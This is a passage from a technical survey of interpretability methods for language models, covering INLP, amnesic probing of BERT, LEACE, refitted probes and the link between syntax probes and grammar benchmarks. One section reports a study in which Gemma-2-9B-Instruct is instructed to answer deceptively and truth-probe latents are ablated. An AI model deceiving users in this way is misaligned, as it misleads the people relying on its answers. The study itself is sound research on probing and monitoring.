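Apart from its constant, the classifier's output on the new vector is w·h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)‖w‖² = 0, so the classifier gives the same answer for every word. In matrix form, h′ = Ph with P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖². With more labels, the weights form a matrix W with one row per label, and P removes every direction in the span of those rows. The resulting vectors lie in the nullspace of W, the set of all h for which Wh = 0.

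The earlier made-up example of four nouns shows why one round may not be enough. There, x₁ contains a singular/plural signal plus noise, x₂ contains the same noise, and the best classifier has weights w = (1, −1). For noun A, w·h = 3 − 2 = 1 and ‖w‖² = 2, so the new vector is (3, 2) − ½(1, −1) = (2.5, 2.5).

| Noun | Before | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| A (plural) | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |
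| B (plural) | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| C (singular) | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| D (singular) | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) |

The original classifier now outputs zero for every noun, but a new classifier that predicts "plural" whenever x₁ is above −2 gets three of the four nouns right. A second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves every vector at (0, 0), which erases grammatical number along with all other information.

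Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on static vectors for words associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP, but a classifier with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%. INLP therefore removes only what a linear classifier can find, and a model's nonlinear layers may be able to use what remains.

### Amnesic probing

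In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which features BERT needs to predict words. They used INLP to remove a feature from the final layer's vectors, passed the changed vectors to BERT's word-prediction step, and measured how much accuracy dropped.

Removing many directions could hurt any model, whatever those directions contain. The control was to remove the same number of random directions. If this did as much damage as removing the directions the probe found, the experiment gave no evidence that BERT used the feature.

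The table gives their results for text in which BERT could see every word, including the one it had to predict. Before any directions were removed, its accuracy was about 94%. The table's count of removed directions is the number of rounds times the number of labels, which is an upper limit on the actual number. BERT's vectors have 768 units.

| Feature | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
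|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Where phrases start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Where phrases end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The evidence is strongest for parts of speech. Removing the 12 tags lowered BERT's accuracy by about 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for removing random directions. For dependency links, removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much as INLP did, so most of the 87-point drop is weak evidence that BERT uses syntax. Removing phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, even though probes could predict them with 83% to 85% accuracy. BERT may have used them in earlier layers.

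Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a feature's importance for word prediction. The Spearman correlation was close to zero (they print it as 8.5, presumably meaning 0.085), with a p-value of 0.871. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because with only six features, a correlation would have had to be about 0.89 or more to be significant.

The result also depends on how importance is measured. The total drop in accuracy is large for dependency links partly because INLP removed nearly every direction. If importance is instead measured as the extra damage compared with random removal, its correlation with probe accuracy is 0.58. That is not significant with six features either, but it points to a different conclusion. It is safer to conclude only that phrase boundaries had a good probe score and that removing them had no measurable effect.

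Elazar and colleagues then hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in most of its training. Accuracy before any removal was now about 57%. Removing dependency links and removing random directions both lowered it to 4.67%. Each procedure nominally removed 820 directions, more than the number of units, so both had probably erased the vectors almost completely. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes this general weakness of INLP, in which each projection shortens the vectors and enough projections reduce them to zero.

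For the 12 part-of-speech tags, the damage with hidden words depended heavily on the kind of word:

| Hidden word | Accuracy before (%) | After removing part of speech (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 4.3 | 72.9 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 16.6 | 83.5 |
| Pronoun | 70.3 | 33.2 | 61.9 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 35.0 | 44.9 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 34.3 | 38.9 |

BERT often replaced grammatical words, such as "and", with words that carry more meaning, such as "rotate". This pattern is more convincing than the overall drop, because we would expect it if the model had lost information about which part of speech belongs in the gap.

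Removing a feature from an early layer is harder to interpret. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers could rebuild much of the information from nonlinear traces or from other tokens. So even if the removal has little effect on word prediction, BERT may still use the feature after recovering it in later layers.

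### LEACE

INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weights do not point in the direction in which the feature changes the activations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes a single projection that removes the difference between the two labels' average vectors. The projection removed linear gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

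*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that if every label has the same average vector, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, and that the converse also holds. The first direction has a short proof. For a convex loss, replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its label cannot increase the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, that average is its output on the label's average vector. If the average vectors are all equal, this output is the same for every label, so the predictor cannot beat a constant guess.

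Equal averages also mean that every unit has zero covariance with every label. Many transformations achieve this, so LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared change:

r(h) = h − M⁺ Q M (h − μ)

Here μ is the average vector. M is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Q keeps only the directions in the whitened space that covary with the labels, and M⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of the vector that covaries with the labels. It requires no classifier training, and with k labels it removes at most k − 1 directions.

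For two labels, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − a (w·(h − μ))

where w holds the weights of a least-squares probe and a is that probe's activation pattern, the quantity that shows how much each unit changes with the probe's output. INLP subtracts a multiple of the weights, whereas LEACE subtracts a multiple of the pattern.

In the example with four nouns, the weights are (1, −1), the pattern is (1, 0) and the average vector is zero. LEACE therefore subtracts the signal, x₁ − x₂, from x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. Nouns A and C both become (2, 2), and B and D both become (−2, −2). No classifier can now distinguish plural from singular, but the noise remains.

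| Method | Vector for noun A | Average squared change, all four nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | 9 |
| Removing the difference of averages | (0, 2) | 5 |
| LEACE | (2, 2) | 1 |

A smaller change to the representations makes the experiment easier to interpret, since less of the drop in the model's performance can come from unrelated damage. *LEACE* also describes "concept scrubbing", which applies the method to each layer in turn to stop later layers from rebuilding the feature.

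The guarantee covers only linear predictors, so a nonlinear layer may still find the feature. It holds exactly for the data from which the researcher calculated the averages and covariances, but only approximately for new sentences. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still be useful for ranking examples when the averages are equal, because ranking is not a convex loss. The same is true of accuracy, as the next example shows.

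### Removing too much or too little

Kumar and colleagues raised the more basic objection in 2022 that removing one feature can also remove features that correlate with it. In an invented example, suppose one unit is 1 when the verb is in the past tense and −1 when it is in the present. Another is 1 when the sentence contains "yesterday" and −1 when it contains "today". Past and present are equally common, and the two units agree in 80% of sentences.

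| Removal | Logistic regression for tense, accuracy (%) | Variance left in the time-expression unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| One round of INLP | 80 | 1 |
| Two rounds of INLP | 50 | 0 |
| LEACE | 50 | 0.64 |

The first round of INLP deletes the tense unit. A new classifier can still predict tense from the time expression, so INLP continues and deletes the time-expression unit too. If the model predicts words using only the time expression, its performance will drop sharply, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the model uses tense. LEACE does less damage, but like any method that makes tense linearly unpredictable, it has to remove the part of the time expression that covaries with tense.

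LEACE also leaves some information about tense in this example. The average of the second unit is now the same for both tenses, so logistic regression can do no better than guessing. But a rule that predicts "past" whenever the unit is above zero is right for 80% of sentences. The averages are equal because the exceptions have values farther from zero. A test of removal should therefore use more than one kind of classifier.

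Random directions do not control for this problem, because they match the number of directions removed but not their correlation with other features. As another control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true label back as an additional input and fine-tuned the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovered, they attributed the damage to losing the removed feature. With hidden words, however, restoring the 12 part-of-speech tags raised accuracy to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. The true tag of a hidden word is a hint that BERT did not have before, and it could make up for unrelated information that INLP had destroyed.

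*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) credits Canby and colleagues with emphasising two requirements for these interventions. An intervention should be complete, removing all of the target feature, and selective, leaving other features alone. In the example, one round of INLP is perfectly selective but incomplete, and two rounds are complete but not selective. Later methods try to protect particular information during removal. SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, removes a feature linearly while preserving the covariance between the representation and the labels of a chosen task.

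### Checking with a refitted probe

As a shortcut, many studies remove only the direction that a single probe uses. *Refit the Probe* trains a new probe on the changed activations to test whether this removes the feature. The paper studies models that track states such as the current depth of nested brackets.

The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every combination of model and task. For bracket depth in a Transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal. Removing all the directions in the probe's weight matrix made no difference. In repeats with several random seeds, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases.

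The simplest explanation is that the representation stores the feature more than once. If it is (y, y), a probe may use only the first unit. Removing that unit leaves (0, y), and a new probe can use the second. The model's later layers may fail completely if they use the first copy, or not at all if they use the second, although the feature is still present in both cases. In the bracket task, removing one direction lowered the model's accuracy by nearly a third, while the new probe was as accurate as before. The size of the drop therefore does not show whether the model needs the feature.

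*Refit the Probe* then used INLP to remove whole subspaces and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. In two pretrained models, fine-tuned for these tasks, removing the full INLP subspace reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces reduced it by less than 3%. Some of these representations had seemed unimportant when only one direction was removed.

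Standardising can produce another false negative. A probe weight of w on a standardised unit becomes w/σ on the original unit, where σ is the unit's standard deviation, so units that hardly vary can dominate the direction that the researcher removes from the original vectors. In a pretrained Mamba model, the probe direction for one task carried no more variance than a random direction. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while removing the full subspace destroyed almost all of the model's performance.

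These models were trained to output the state that the probe predicted, so they used it, as we would expect. A linguistic feature such as tense is only one of many influences on a language model's output, so removing it should have a smaller effect. The same check applies to any feature and requires only one more probe. But a partial recovery is ambiguous, as in the tense example, where the new probe reached 80% by using the time expression after the tense unit was removed.

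### Maps that do the work themselves

Researchers can also replace a feature's value instead of deleting it. For instance, they might hypothesize that part of a model's representation stores whether the subject is singular or plural, and that the model uses this to choose the verb form. They learn a map that converts the representation into new coordinates, one of which should hold the subject's number. They then replace that coordinate with its value from a sentence with a plural subject, convert the result back, and check whether the model changes "walks" to "walk" as predicted.

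Such a test is informative only if the map is simple. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that overly flexible maps can make even a random network appear to follow a proposed algorithm. A powerful enough map could identify the sentence from its vector, compute the answer that the hypothesis predicts, and construct a vector that makes the network give that answer. A probe that learns the task itself poses a similar problem. Researchers can guard against this by limiting the map, for example to a rotation, and by running the same test on untrained models.

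### Latents that the probe and the model share

A probe's direction may affect the model's output even if much of what the probe relies on does not. Tiwari and colleagues studied this in Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. Their probe predicted each statement's truth from layer 20. Truth is not a linguistic feature, but the same method could test a probe for tense or number.

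A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents let them split the probe's output into parts:

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢ is its direction. One ranking ordered the latents by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how strongly the probe responds to each direction. Another ordered them by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each latent. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.10. Their top 200 latents had 22 in common, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

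Tiwari and colleagues then removed latents by subtracting their contributions fᵢdᵢ from the representation, and counted how often the answer changed. Removing latents near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Removing an equal number that were near the top of only the probe's ranking changed 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The gap between shared and probe-only latents was smaller when they ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared latents then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only latents and 1.0% for random ones.

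Ranking latents by w·dᵢ ignores how active they are, so a rarely active latent can rank first. Tiwari and colleagues also selected latents by their contribution to the probe's output, which takes their activations into account. The table compares sets of 16 latents.

| Latents removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6 | 0.40 |
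| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Model's output most sensitive to them | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The selection that affected the model most used only information from the probe and the activations. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did influence the model in this experiment. The title *Decodability is Not Causality* is therefore stronger than the results support. The failure came from judging latents by the probe's weights alone, and ranking units by their weights has a similar weakness.

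In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared latents changed 86 of the model's answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy did not rise, so the removal made the model less likely to answer "True" rather than more honest. The main results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance in 32 models

If models rely on the syntax that probes find, models with better probe scores might also handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three probes to recover parse trees: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant that rotates the representations and scales each axis, and a probe that predicts which word each word depends on. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each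 word's lookup-table vector from its representation.

They measured grammatical performance with the minimal pairs of BLiMP. A model succeeds on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. They then fitted a regression with one data point per model:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
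| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, with rotation and scaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the slopes is significant. Adjusted R² includes a correction for the number of predictors, so it can be negative.

For the two structural probes, the only one of BLiMP's 13 groups of grammatical phenomena with a significant slope was the agreement of words such as "himself" with the words they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this result because the scores of a control probe that had nothing to do with syntax also correlated significantly with one group, irregular word forms. The control probe predicted the distance between static word vectors. With many comparisons between probes and grammatical tests, some will look related by chance.

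They also compared the probe's and the model's successes on individual pairs, using two difficult test sets for subject-verb agreement and two for sentences such as "What did she buy?", where "what" is the object of a later verb. For each pair, they checked whether the probe found the most relevant link in the grammatical sentence, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred that sentence. In three of the four test sets, for most models, only one of the two succeeded on about 40% to 60% of the pairs.

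The overall regression shows no significant relationship, but it is too imprecise to rule one out. For the structural probe, the slope's 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.30, which is compatible with no relationship but also with a gain of 3 points on BLiMP for every 10 points on the probe. The correlation is 0.28, with an interval of about −0.07 to 0.57. A study of 32 independent models would need a true correlation of about 0.48 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These models are not fully independent, since several belong to the same families, such as GPT-2 and Pythia.

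The interval makes a very strong relationship unlikely. A correlation of 0.57 would explain about a third of the variance between models, so a probe score is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar directly.

This kind of regression cannot show whether a model uses syntax. All 32 models might encode parse trees well and depend on them, while their BLiMP scores differ for other reasons, such as how well they know rare words. Removing the parse trees from any one model's representations could still ruin its performance. A significant slope would not have proved that the models use syntax either, because larger or better-trained models could encode syntax better and score higher on BLiMP without one causing the other. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the representations.

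### Grammaticality probes and sentence probability

BLiMP measures grammar through sentence probability, which may not reflect everything a model encodes about grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but the mistake is common, so a model may assign it a higher probability than a long and unusual grammatical sentence. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* compares sentence probability with a linear probe on the last token's vector. The researchers trained the probe on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, together with copies they damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words.

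Across six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe generally did better than probability on English tests of grammaticality, including BLiMP. The researchers also applied the English probe to other languages without retraining it. The table gives the results for the largest model, Gemma-2-9B. For single sentences, the score is the chance that a random grammatical sentence ranks above a random ungrammatical one. For minimal pairs, it is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence ranks higher.

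| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish, single sentences | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Italian, single sentences | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian, single sentences | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese, single sentences | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese, minimal pairs | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Dutch, minimal pairs | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The probe's advantage on single sentences is partly due to probability being a weak baseline there. Log-probability per token still depends on how common the words are and how predictable the topic is. Minimal pairs hold most of this constant, and the results on them are mixed. Probability did better than the probe in all four models tested in Dutch, but the probe did better in all four in Chinese.

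The probe's scores correlated only weakly with probability, so the hidden states contain information about grammaticality that sentence probability does not show clearly. This could help explain why the probe scores in Agarwal and colleagues' study predicted so little about BLiMP. But their probes recovered parse trees, which carry different information from judgements of grammaticality.

The model may use grammaticality to predict words even if the correlation is weak. Grammar may affect its choice between two similar words, such as "is" and "are", while topic and vocabulary determine most of the difference between whole sentences. Researchers could test this by removing grammaticality at every layer with LEACE and measuring BLiMP accuracy again, alongside a control that removes random directions. Removing one probe's direction would probably not be enough, because probes trained on small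 random subsets of units could also predict grammaticality, so a refitted probe could still predict it from other units.
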